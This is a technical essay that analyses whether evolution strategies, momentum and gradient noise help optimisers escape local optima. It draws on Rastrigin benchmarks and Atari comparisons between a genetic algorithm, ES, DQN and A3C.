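The aim is to find the function's lowest point, at zero. With A = 1 and α = 2π, the function has seven minima along each coordinate and so 7ᴺ in N dimensions, or about 3 × 10⁸⁴ when N = 100. One might expect the required population to grow as fast as the number of minima.

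Hansen and Kern (2004), in *Evaluating the CMA Evolution Strategy on Multimodal Test Functions*, tested an older evolution strategy, CMA-ES. It draws offspring around a central point, moves that point to a weighted average of the best half, and adapts the size and shape of its mutations. They ran it 100 times at each population size, in 2 to 80 dimensions. On the Rastrigin function, the population needed for a given success rate grew more slowly than the number of dimensions. In a separate comparison with tuned population sizes, the total number of evaluations rose from about 69,000 in 20 dimensions to about a million in 100.

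Schönenberger and Beyer (2023), in *On a Population Sizing Model for Evolution Strategies*, worked out why. They treat the ripples as random noise on top of the bowl. A strategy that averages its µ best offspring settles at a distance from the centre where progress down the bowl balances the noise, and a larger µ brings it closer. To succeed, it has to settle inside the central basin. The noise grows as √N, so µ has to grow as √N to compensate. All N coordinates have to be inside the basin at once, which adds a further factor:

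µ ∝ √N · ln N.

Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 therefore requires a population only about 20 times larger. In 100 dimensions, with 100 parents and 200 offspring, 88% of runs reached the global minimum.

The strategy jumps over individual ripples only while its mutation size is at least about as large as the distance between them, so a run that shrinks its mutations too early gets trapped. A 2024 follow-up by Schönenberger and Beyer, *On a Population Sizing Model for Evolution Strategies in Multimodal Landscapes*, reports that with 50 parents in 100 dimensions, halving the rate at which the mutation size adapts raised the share of successful runs from 12% to 60%.

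The formula doesn't directly apply to the Atari GA, which never averages its parents and never changes σ. Averaging isn't strictly necessary, since *Evolutionary optimization in multimodal search space* reports that a strategy with only mutation and selection efficiently crossed the barriers of a modified Rastrigin function. But that strategy adapted its step size. The GA's σ is fixed at 0.002, so it would cross ripples this way only if they were about 0.002 apart.

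Rastrigin is solvable because there is a bowl under its ripples. Hansen and Kern also tried a skewed version, which stretches one side of each coordinate by a factor of ten. CMA-ES failed on it at every population size except in very low dimensions. The number of local optima is a poor guide to difficulty. Schönenberger and Beyer studied another standard test function in *Success Rate of Evolution Strategies on the Multimodal Griewank Function*. Its minima multiply with the number of dimensions, yet the problem gets easier. A game in which the return slopes towards the wrong behaviour has no bowl like Rastrigin's to guide the search, so success on Rastrigin is little evidence of success on such a game.

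Gradients can still be useful on Rastrigin, despite its many local optima. Schönenberger and Beyer point out that restarting a gradient method at random would take a number of restarts that grows exponentially with the dimension. But Hansen and Kern's comparison includes a method that combines gradient-based local searches with smoothing over the optima they find, which exposes the underlying bowl. In 30 dimensions, with its parameters tuned to the problem, this method needed about 230,000 evaluations, roughly 1.5 times the 147,000 that CMA-ES needed.

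## How evolution strategies and momentum get past local optima

Evolution strategies (ES) and momentum both follow a slope, but either can cross a valley without relying on a lucky mutation. ES climbs the return averaged over random changes to the weights, and this averaging may remove a small valley. Momentum can carry the weights across a valley because it keeps them moving for a while after the slope ends.

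### Deriving the ES update

ES replaces the return J(θ) with its average over noisy copies of the weights,

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)],

where σε is the same kind of noise as in the GA's mutations. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, set out how to find the slope of J_σ without differentiating J. Write z = θ + σε for the weights of one copy, and p(z; θ) for their probability density, which is a normal distribution centred on θ. Then

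J_σ(θ) = ∫ J(z) p(z; θ) dz.

Now θ appears only in the density, so J needs no derivative. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, and for a normal distribution ∇log p(z; θ) = (z − θ)/σ² = ε/σ. This gives

∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[J(θ + σε) ε].

ES estimates this average from n copies. The formula works even where J has sudden jumps and no gradient of its own.

Subtracting J(θ) from every return leaves the average unchanged, because ε averages to zero. Each term then compares a copy with the original, as in finite differences. Salimans and colleagues test perturbations in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, so each pair contributes

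(J(θ + σε) − J(θ − σε)) ε / 2σ.

They also replace the returns with their ranks, and report that this makes ES less likely to fall into local optima early in training. With ranks, ES no longer strictly follows the slope of the average return, because the highest return gets the same weight however large it is.

Policy gradient methods blur the return too, by adding noise to the actions. Salimans and colleagues describe the two kinds of smoothing as quite similar, and their main argument for ES over long episodes is about noise. A policy gradient estimate contains one random term for every time step, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to the length of the episode. The variance of the ES estimate doesn't depend on the length. ES could therefore win on a long task simply because its gradient is less noisy, with no local optimum involved. (Policy gradient methods can reduce their variance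 by discounting later rewards or forecasting returns, at the risk of some bias.)

### How blurring removes small peaks

Take the function

f(x) = −x² + cos(2πx),

which is the one-dimensional Rastrigin function with A = 1, turned upside down and shifted by a constant. (The standard version has A = 10, which makes the ripples ten times as high.) Its highest peak is at x = 0, and there are three lower ones on each side, near ±0.95, ±1.90 and ±2.82. A gradient method that starts at x = 1.1 climbs to 0.95 and stops.

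Now average f over normal noise of size σ. The x² term becomes x² + σ², so the broad hill keeps its shape. The ripple becomes

E[cos(2π(x + σε))] = exp(−2π²σ²) cos(2πx),

because the noise is symmetric and the sine part cancels. *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the same factor for the standard version. The smoothed function is

f_σ(x) = −x² − σ² + exp(−2π²σ²) cos(2πx).

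| σ | Height of the ripple | Side peaks left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 |

A side peak exists only where the ripple is steep enough to cancel the slope of the hill. The hill is steepest far out, so as σ increases, the outer pair of side peaks disappears first, at σ ≈ 0.08, followed by the middle pair at 0.17 and the inner pair at 0.27. Above 0.27, following the slope uphill leads to x = 0 from any starting point.

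This function is harder for a GA with σ = 0.27. From the peak at 0.95, an offspring has to move at least 0.72, or about 2.7σ, to reach equally high ground on the central hill, and about one in 250 does. ES with a slightly larger σ has no valley to cross, so its steps can be arbitrarily small.

Smoothing multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of wavelength L along any one direction by exp(−2π²σ²/L²), regardless of how many other weights there are. Removing the ripple therefore usually takes a σ of around a quarter of its wavelength.

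### Blurring also removes narrow high peaks

Smoothing flattens good peaks as readily as bad ones. A bell-shaped peak of height H and width w (its standard deviation) has a height of

H · w/√(w² + σ²)

after smoothing in one dimension. With σ = 0.3, a spike of height 10 and width 0.01 shrinks to 0.33, while a hill of height 1 and width 1 only falls to 0.96. ES would prefer the hill, although the spike is ten times higher.

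With d weights, the factor becomes (1 + σ²/w²)^(−d/2). In 1,000 dimensions, a peak ten times as wide as σ in every direction keeps only 0.7% of its height. A peak of this shape survives only if it is wide compared with σ√d, the length of the whole perturbation.

Too much smoothing can also lead to a poor local optimum. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) describes an experiment on minimising the function x² + 10x·sin(x). Averaged over 1,000 runs, plain gradient descent mostly got stuck in poor minima, while a smoothed, noisy version escaped them. With more smoothing, the method converged to x = 0, the minimum of x² alone. That point is only a local minimum of the full function, which is 0 there and about −25 at the global minima near x = ±4.7, although the paper describes it as close to them.

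The usual remedy is to start with a lot of smoothing and reduce it in stages. Salimans and colleagues kept σ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting it during training.

### How far momentum coasts

Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step:

v ← βv + g, θ ← θ + αv,

where g is the current gradient, α is the learning rate and β, the momentum setting, is between 0 and 1. On a constant slope, v builds up to g(1 + β + β² + …) = g/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, the steps grow from αg to 10αg, and reach 90% of that after 22 steps.

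If the gradient then disappears, the next steps are 9αg, 8.1αg, 7.3αg and so on, for a total of 90αg. In general, the weights coast a further

αgβ/(1 − β)².

For β = 0.8, the steps reach only 5αg and the weights coast 20αg. For β = 0.99, they coast 9,900αg. Momentum can carry the weights across a plateau if their steps are large enough when they reach it and the plateau is narrow enough.

A valley is harder to cross because the gradient on its near side pushes the weights back. If β = 0.9 and the return falls as steeply as it rose before, the weights move 24αg into the valley in six steps and then turn back.

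The coasting distance is proportional to the learning rate, so momentum doesn't help cross a gap of fixed width when the learning rate is small enough. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of data. It reports a proof that momentum makes no difference to optimisation at small learning rates, and experiments in which momentum added little at practical learning rates when noise dominated the gradient.

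Momentum looks more useful near saddle points. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) proves that a larger momentum setting can help SGD escape a saddle faster, because momentum amplifies movement along the escape direction. *A Diffusion Approximation Theory of Momentum SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) analyses one particular problem and also finds that momentum helps near saddles.

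These findings are compatible. When the learning rate is small, raising it can lengthen the steps without momentum. But near a saddle with one very sharp direction, a higher rate would make plain gradient descent overshoot. In the earlier example of such a saddle, plain gradient descent needed about 7,000 steps to escape, while momentum with β = 0.9 needs about 750 at the same learning rate.

The ES in the 2017 Atari comparison used Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. On a constant slope with the usual settings, Adam moves each weight by the learning rate α per step and coasts about 9α further after the slope ends. Noise shortens this distance, because random errors largely cancel in the sum of past gradients but still raise the estimate of gradient size. An ES run can therefore use momentum and still hardly coast.

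### Noise in the gradient

Random errors in the gradient can also help a method escape, especially from saddle points. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past saddles, even from natural random starting points on well-behaved functions. Gradient descent with occasional random perturbations takes only polynomial time.

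Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, showed that the number of steps perturbed gradient descent needs to find an approximate local minimum hardly depends on the number of weights, d. At such a point, the gradient is no larger than ε and no direction curves downwards by more than √(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the curvature can change. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which is nearly as fast as gradient descent reaches any point with a small gradient, including saddles. With gradients estimated from random batches, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁴ if each batch's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, and otherwise there is an extra factor of d. An earlier bound for SGD had a factor of d⁴, which is about 2.6 × 10²⁶ for four million weights.

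Plateaus also count as successes under this definition, since they have tiny gradients and little curvature, so the guarantee doesn't cover escaping from them. Noise in a policy gradient method can't always move the weights off a plateau either. The estimated gradient can be exactly zero, as in the risky-path example, and then it contains no noise to move them.

Gradient noise can also get SGD out of some local optima, by a mechanism similar to that of ES. In *An Alternative View*, Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018) split each SGD step into an exact gradient step and a random displacement. They found that the points just before each displacement follow, on average, gradient descent on a smoothed loss. The width of the smoothing is the learning rate times the noise in the gradient. They proved that if the smoothed slope leads towards some target point from everywhere in the region, then with a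 probability of at least one half SGD gets close to that point and stays there for a long time.

They illustrated this by running SGD on a roughly bowl-shaped function covered in spikes, from 100 random starting points at each noise level. Without noise, the runs ended in many different local minima. With moderate noise, they all ended around the centre, mostly within 1.5 of it, and with too much noise they wandered at random. Restarting from that central region with less noise brought the runs closer to the minimum.

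The local optima that noise provably removes may be extremely shallow. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) considers a smooth function that the optimiser can evaluate only through an approximation, which may be wrong by up to ν at any point and so have extra local minima. It proves that SGD on a smoothed version of the approximation avoids these extra minima if ν is at most of the order of ε^1.5/d. For ε = 0.01 and d = 4 million weights, that is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring constants. Noise may well remove deeper minima in practice, but this theorem doesn't cover them.

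Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that training a network by mutation and selection is equivalent, in the limit of small mutations, to gradient descent on the loss with added Gaussian noise. A method that never estimates a gradient may therefore still follow one, so a genetic algorithm's success is not in itself evidence that it jumps past local optima.

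### Five small landscapes

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest demonstration of ES crossing a gap. It compares ES with a finite-difference method on five artificial landscapes, each with only two weights and no noise in the reward. The finite-difference method estimates the slope by making tiny changes to one weight at a time, and has no momentum unless stated otherwise.

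| Landscape | Shape | ES | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | a smooth hill with a zero-reward hole at the summit | σ = 0.16 settles in the middle of the hole; σ = 0.04 stays far enough away for most copies to miss the hole; σ = 0.002 stops at its edge | stops at the edge |
| Narrowing Path | a ridge that gets higher but narrower | σ = 0.12 stops early; smaller σ gets further | reaches the end |
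| Fleeting Peaks | a row of small peaks on the way to the highest one | σ = 0.16 passes over them; σ = 0.048 hops between them and sticks on the last; σ = 0.002 sticks on the first | sticks on the first |
| Gradient Gap | a slope interrupted by a flat strip with zero reward | σ = 0.18 crosses; smaller σ does not | crosses only with momentum of 0.8 or more |
| Gradient Cliff | the same slope with nothing better beyond the edge | σ = 0.18 stays on the high ground | with momentum of 0.8 or more, runs off the edge |

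Fleeting Peaks adds an extra weight to the ripple example. The Donut and Narrowing Path show the drawback of smoothing. In the Donut, ES with a wide distribution maximises the average reward of its copies by putting the centre where the reward is zero, which is a bad result if the central network is to be the final policy.

ES and momentum behave differently on the last two landscapes. When ES reaches the edge of the gap, copies that land in the gap score zero and push the average back, while copies that land beyond it score well and pull the average forward. Wide ES has enough copies on the far side to cross. At the cliff, no copies beyond the edge score well, so ES stays where it is. Momentum carries the weights over the edge in both cases, because it depends only on the slope they have already crossed.

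The threshold of 0.8 is specific to this gap. The coasting formula implies that a wider gap, a gentler slope or a lower learning rate would require more momentum.

Lehman and colleagues remark that a GA's population could also cross a gap, but only if something better lies beyond it. This is a simple form of the jumping hypothesis, but they didn't run a GA on any of the five landscapes.

### The humanoid test

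Lehman and colleagues then tested whether ES also tends to settle in wide, flat regions when it trains a real policy network. They trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, and compared ES with the GA and with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour.

They trained ten networks with each method until the average score was about 6,000, which they considered a competent walk. ES used σ = 0.02. The GA used σ = 0.00224, because with larger mutations too few offspring kept or improved on their parents' performance. For each network, they measured the average score over 1,000 episodes, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies and tested each copy in 100 episodes. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original.

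With perturbations of σ = 0.02, the ES networks were the most robust, followed by TRPO's and then the GA's. Even with perturbations of only σ = 0.00224, the size used when they evolved, the GA networks were less robust than TRPO's.

The ES result is expected if ES maximises the average return of its noisy copies, since the test used the same noise as training. It doesn't show that ES escaped any local optima, because all three methods had reached about the same score and nobody had shown that TRPO or the GA was stuck. TRPO also needed less simulation. Its 350 iterations took about 21.5 million time steps, while ES used a million episodes and the GA used more than 62 million.

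The GA result counts against the idea that good policies are dense around other good policies. If the median mutation seriously damages a policy, most mutations make the policy worse, and the GA depends on a small minority of its offspring.

### What ES follows in a large network

A two-weight example is a poor guide to whether ES can still search across gaps in a network with four million weights. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) compared ES with stochastic gradient descent on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Because the task is supervised, they could compute the true gradient for each batch by backpropagation and compare it with the ES estimate. The network had 3,274,634 weights, and ES used σ = 0.002 with 10,000 perturbed copies per update.

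The average correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was only 3.9%. It would be low even on a perfectly straight slope, where n random directions in d dimensions give a correlation of only about √(n/d), or 5.5% here. By comparison, the true gradients from two different batches had a correlation of 39%.

After 2,000 updates, ES still classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for SGD. Zhang and colleagues then imitated ES by adding random noise to the true gradient until the correlation matched. The imitation's learning curve was almost identical to ES's, including the small fluctuations, which came from the batches. Because the imitation took less computation, they used it to predict ES's accuracy after 40,000 updates. It the predicted accuracy was 98.39% at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at 20%, compared with 99.11% for SGD. Reaching a correlation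 of 20% took about 274,000 copies per update.

In this experiment, ES behaved like a noisy gradient method and did not benefit from smoothing. But MNIST has no misleading rewards, and Zhang and colleagues note that noisy reinforcement learning tasks would probably need a larger σ. ES resembles ordinary finite differences less as σ grows.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that the distinction between ES and finite differences fades in high dimensions. Their finite-difference method perturbs all the weights at once and divides the change in return by the length of the perturbation, which ES doesn't do. But with many weights, every perturbation has almost the same length, so dividing by it only rescales the estimate. For the humanoid network with σ = 0.02, the length is 8.17, give or take 0.014. The remaining difference between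 the two estimates is random and shrinks as the number of copies grows.

This proof doesn't show that either estimate equals the true gradient. In the landscapes of Lehman and colleagues, finite differences used tiny changes, whereas here both methods measure the return about σ√d from the current parameters. Raisbeck and colleagues say that the shared estimate approximates the true gradient only if σ is small. They think ES is unlikely to work well at larger values, because ordinary finite differences would then have to work equally well.

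A simple example shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose that near the current weights

f(x) = x₁(1 − r²/R²),

where r is the distance moved in all the other directions combined. The true slope along x₁ is 1, so increasing x₁ helps as long as the other weights stay where they are. In the noisy copies they don't. The average of r² is about σ²d, so the slope of the smoothed function is

1 − σ²d/R².

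For four million weights and σ = 0.002, σ²d is 16. If R = 3, the smoothed slope is about −0.78, and ES will decrease x₁ however many copies it tests. With enough copies, finite differences of the same size will point the same way.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the general result. Second-order curvature doesn't bias the average ES gradient, because the effects of ε and −ε cancel. Third-order terms, like the one in the example, can bias it by an amount proportional to σ²d. They distinguish three regimes for a growing number of weights:

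- If σ√d shrinks to zero, the ES gradient converges to the true gradient.
- If σ√d stays roughly constant, some of the bias from higher-order terms remains.
- If σ√d grows without limit, the ES gradient can grow without limit too, even on some smooth functions.

In the first regime ES is just a noisy gradient method, and in the other two it may follow a different slope. The theorems assume that the length of the weight vector doesn't grow with d and don't specify the constants, so the value of σ√d isn't enough to identify the regime. On MNIST σ√d was 3.6, and adding noise to the true gradient still reproduced the ES learning curve. For the humanoid it was 8.2, and the ES networks were clearly different from TRPO's.

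### How wide a gap ES can cross

A different slope can carry ES across a gap, but only a fairly narrow one. Like the GA's mutations, its perturbations rarely move more than about 2σ along any single direction. Suppose a better region, worth H more, starts a distance b away in one direction. It adds

(H/σ) · φ(b/σ)

to the smoothed slope, where φ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. If the returns of the n copies vary with a standard deviation of s, the random error in the estimated slope is about s/(σ√n).

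With 10,000 copies and H = s, the signal is 5.4 times the error at a distance of 2σ and 0.44 times at 3σ. The signal is the same in every update and the errors are random, so the accumulated signal matches the accumulated error after about five updates at 3σ, 5,600 at 4σ and 45 million at 5σ. ES therefore has about the same reach as the GA, three or four times σ. This calculation leaves out any slope leading back to the old peak, which ES would also have to overcome.

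However, ES can often use a larger σ. On the humanoid task, its σ was nine times the GA's, so by this estimate it could cross gaps nine times as wide in any one direction.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) help to explain why ES can tolerate larger mutations. They trained a network of 60,000 weights on MNIST, using 16 perturbed copies per update and σ = 0.04, and fine-tuned language models of about seven billion weights using 30 copies. In both cases, after an initial period, practically every perturbed copy was worse than the original network, yet the original kept improving.

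This is possible because all the perturbations are about equally long and so do about the same amount of general damage. The remaining differences between copies still depend on which way the return slopes, and averaging all the copies uses this information. A GA with the same σ would never replace its elite, because no single offspring would be better. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the network a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies. This improved the network, but less than averaging did.

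Making σ smaller produced better copies but slower learning, because the differences between them got lost in measurement noise. Their model of the trade-off puts the best value at

σ* = (2N²/tr(Q²))^(1/4),

where N is the standard deviation of the noise in a measured reward, Q is the matrix of curvatures and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. Four times as much noise therefore calls for a σ twice as large. The width of any nearby valley doesn't enter the formula, so a σ chosen for fast learning removes a particular local optimum only if that optimum happens to be narrow enough.

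The same results show why local optima are hard to identify. If 1,000 perturbed copies of a network all perform worse than the original, the network may still be on an ordinary slope that the perturbations were too large to reveal. A test for a local optimum therefore needs much smaller perturbations, and more episodes per copy to detect the smaller differences in return.

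## The Atari experiments and what explains them

The jumping hypothesis comes from a set of Atari results. Such and colleagues ran their GA five times on each of 13 games. For each run, they took the best network from any generation and averaged its score over 200 more episodes. They then reported the median of the five runs. They took their scores for DQN, A3C and ES from earlier papers, which gave no error bars.

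Five of the 13 games were chosen because ES does well on them and four because ES does badly. The other four were taken in alphabetical order. With a billion frames of play, the GA had the best score on three games, DQN on three, ES on three and A3C on four. The table shows the three games that the GA won and four that it clearly lost. Higher scores are better, and scores in Skiing are always negative.

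| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

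In head-to-head comparisons, the GA beat each of the three rivals on six games, but some of these wins were tiny, such as 476 points to DQN's 473 on Gravitar. The GA was never the best method on the four games chosen in alphabetical order (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis). Four games are too few to prove anything, but the GA could easily have looked worse on a different set of games.

The GA's scores are also hard to compare with A3C's because the test episodes began differently. The GA's test episodes began as its training episodes did, with a random number of moves in which the agent does nothing. The published A3C scores come from episodes that began at positions taken from human play, which test how well an agent copes with unfamiliar situations.

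### What random search achieved

Such and colleagues gave random search about as many frames as the GA, which was enough for at least 50,000 episodes because no episode could last more than 20,000 frames. The best random network outscored DQN on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, and ES on Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing. It outscored A3C on Enduro, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture.

One of the random networks scored 3,620 in an episode of Frostbite, compared with DQN's average of 797. In this game the agent jumps between rows of moving ice to build an igloo, and gets a large reward for entering the igloo once it is complete. The network made a sequence of 17 moves, jumping down four rows and back up three times while avoiding enemies, and then went straight into the igloo. It did the same on the next, harder level. Over 200 other starts, the network had a median score of 3,170,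 so its high score was not just luck. But it was an unusually good find, since the median result for random search on Frostbite was 1,164.

The GA beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Selection and mutation therefore help, but how much they help varies a lot between the three games that the GA won. Random search covered 82% of the distance from DQN's score to the GA's on Skiing, 40% on Venture, and 10% on Frostbite.

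The GA beat A3C on six games, and random search beat A3C on the same six, so selection and mutation weren't needed to do so.

### What an early win shows

In its first generation, the GA passed DQN's final score on Skiing and Venture, and it also passed ES on Skiing and A3C on five games. That generation consists of random networks that the GA hasn't mutated yet, so none of them can have escaped a local optimum. These wins show that good policies exist among the usual starting weights.

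They don't have to be common. If a fraction p of random networks is good enough, the chance that a generation of N networks contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With N = 1,000, half of all runs would win in the first generation if p were about 0.07%, or one starting network in about 1,400. A single gradient run starts from only one network, which would almost certainly not be one that beats the rival.

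A fairer test would give the gradient method the same start, by drawing 1,000 random networks, keeping the best one and training from there. This is easy with ES or a policy gradient method. It makes less sense for DQN, whose network has to predict returns. A random network may give the right action the highest value, but its predictions are still wrong, and correcting them could destroy its good behaviour.

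The GA took longer to pass DQN on some games, needing three generations on Frostbite, five on Asteroids, 11 on Gravitar and 29 on Zaxxon. A network in the third generation has at most two mutations, which move its weights a distance of about 5.7 from their starting point. The starting weight vector has a length of about 26, so the network is still fairly close to where it began.

This can't fully explain the result on Frostbite, where the GA went on to score 4,536. A billion frames there covered at least about 170 generations, judging by the length of the longer runs. If each generation added one mutation, the final network was a distance of about 52 from its starting point, or twice the length of the starting weight vector. Frostbite is the most interesting of the three games for the jumping hypothesis because the GA made most of its progress after the first generation.

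Even so, a big improvement on Frostbite doesn't have to involve crossing a valley. A network that builds the igloo but doesn't enter it may need only a small change to start entering it, and its score would then rise sharply. The GA can take that step up from flat ground without accepting a worse network or jumping over a region of worse ones.

Seaquest, the submarine game that Stanley and Clune used to illustrate a local optimum, is evidence against the hypothesis. If the GA were good at escaping local optima, it should have done well here. It scored 798, less than all three gradient methods, and running it for six times as many frames raised its score only to 850. To stop the same GA from stalling, *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights by Action Sequence* (2019) adds a mechanism that detects stagnation and resamples the population, and tests it on four Atari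 games.

### How easy are the tasks?

Such and colleagues suggest that some Atari games may be easier than they seem from the low scores of well-known algorithms. Testing random networks is one way to check this, because their scores don't depend on any training method.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, applied this idea to five classic control tasks. They drew 10,000 networks for each of three very small architectures and ran every network for 20 episodes without training. The table gives the results for networks with two hidden layers of four units. The last column is the score that only one network in 1,000 exceeded.

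| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 |

CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is trivial. Even among networks with no hidden layer and only eight weights, more than 3% solved it, so one would expect to find a solution within about 33 guesses. Solving CartPole is therefore very weak evidence of a gradient-free method's ability. Pendulum is much harder to solve by guessing, although its networks are just as small.

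Both MountainCar tasks contain obstacles that could stop gradient methods. In the standard version, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and most random networks get the lowest possible score, which creates a large plateau. In the continuous version, Oller and colleagues found that the vast majority of networks sit in a large local optimum, while a few solve the task.

They also sorted the networks by average score, and took a smooth curve as a sign that gradual learning is unlikely to end in a local optimum. This doesn't follow, because two networks with neighbouring ranks can be far apart in parameter space, with a deep valley between them.

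None of this directly measures how hard Atari games are. The largest of these networks without bias terms had 52 weights, and Oller and colleagues name scaling to large networks as a limitation of the method. But they also found that bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input, made random networks worse. That probably does matter for Atari, where the GA started with all biases at zero. On MountainCar, adding biases to the networks with no hidden layer lowered the top 0.1% score from −144.2 to −200, the worst possible result. So how often a random network plays well depends on its architecture and initialisation as well as on the task.

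### Were the gradient methods a fair comparison?

The GA optimises the raw game score summed over the whole episode, while DQN optimises a modified score. In its standard Atari setup, DQN treats every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. It also discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99, so a reward 300 decisions ahead has a weight of about 5%.

This difference could matter on the games that the GA won. In Frostbite, clipping can make a large reward for entering the igloo worth no more than a small reward for a jump. Skiing adds the penalty for missed gates at the end of the run, so discounting means it barely affects the estimated value of the early decisions that caused it. A DQN agent may therefore score badly while optimising its own objective well, without being at a local optimum of the game score. One could test this by training the GA on clipped, discounted rewards.

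But ES also uses the return of the whole episode, and it did even worse than DQN on both games, so something else must explain its low scores.

One possibility is that the ES runs were too short. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, reimplemented OpenAI's ES and compared it with a simpler evolution strategy on eight Atari games. Training for about five times as long significantly improved the simpler strategy in 16 of 24 runs. OpenAI's version also kept improving on several games. On Alien, for example, its three runs went from between 1,522 and 3,040 points to between 2,253 and 4,940. A run that is still improving isn't stuck, so its score after an hour is no evidence of a local optimum. (The GA was still improving too. All 13 of its scores rose in the longer runs.)

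The published ES scores may also be unrepresentative. On Qbert, the original score was 147.5, while three runs of the reimplementation scored 1,250, 1,400 and 8,275 after similar training. On Enduro, the original score of 95 was higher than all three new ones. When runs of the same algorithm differ this much, a comparison based on one published score per game can easily be wrong about which algorithm is better.

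Noisy gradient estimates could also have lowered the scores of ES and A3C, but Such and colleagues did not test whether larger batches would raise them. Noise also affects the GA's choice of parents, but the GA only has to identify some good networks among 1,000, whereas a gradient method has to combine small differences between episodes into a useful direction.

A small attempt to reproduce the GA results did not resolve these questions. *Submission for issue #46* (maomran, 2019) reproduced the paper that Such and colleagues had submitted to ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, using the original code and settings and a single run. One reviewer of the report suggested also checking the DQN results, since Such and colleagues' findings favoured the GA over DQN.

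### Exploration that stays consistent

The GA may also explore better because each mutation lasts for a whole episode. DQN usually explores by occasionally taking a random action (ε-greedy exploration), which the next action may undo.

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, found a way to test the effect of consistency separately from that of mutation and selection. At the start of each episode, their method makes a noisy copy of the network's weights, and the copy plays the whole episode. Training then uses the experience to update the original weights by backpropagation, and the noisy copy never replaces them. So if this method gets past an obstacle, the original weights got past it by following a gradient computed from better data, not by jumping over it.

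After each check, the method multiplies the size of the noise by 1.01 if the noisy copy behaves too much like the original and divides it by 1.01 if the copy behaves too differently. For DQN, Plappert and colleagues set the target difference between the copy and the original to about what ε-greedy exploration would produce. This allows a fair comparison between noise in the weights and noise in the actions.

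A chain of states shows why consistency can be so useful. The agent starts near the left end, where the reward is 0.001, and the reward at the right end is 1. In a chain of 50 states, an agent that picks directions at random has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of going straight to the right end. A noisy network that happens to prefer "right" in every state goes straight there. In the experiment, DQN with parameter noise solved much longer chains than ε-greedy DQN. Plappert and colleagues point out that this task suits the method unusually well because the best action is the same in every state.

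They then trained DQN on 21 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three runs per game. These are the results on the games most relevant to the GA:

| Game | ES | DQN, ε-greedy | DQN, parameter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 370 | 250 | 1,310 |
| Venture | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravitar | 805 | 300 | 250 |
| Enduro | 95 | 1,094 | 1,672.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,390 | 8,335 | 8,920 |

On Frostbite, consistent exploration made DQN's score five times higher. With a fifth of the frames, DQN then scored more than the 797 that ordinary DQN had reached in the GA comparison. The GA's score of 4,536 is still far higher, so consistency may explain part of its advantage on this game. On Venture, consistent exploration made no difference. Parameter noise gave a higher final score than ε-greedy exploration on eight of the 21 games, a lower one on 11 and the same on two, although several of the lower scores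 were within a few per cent. Plappert and colleagues emphasise the learning curves, in which progress often started sooner with parameter noise.

They also report that DQN with parameter noise beat ES on 15 of the 21 games with 25 times less data, though their table of scores shows 13 wins and two ties. Parameter noise explains little of this result, since ε-greedy DQN beat ES on 12 games and tied on two.

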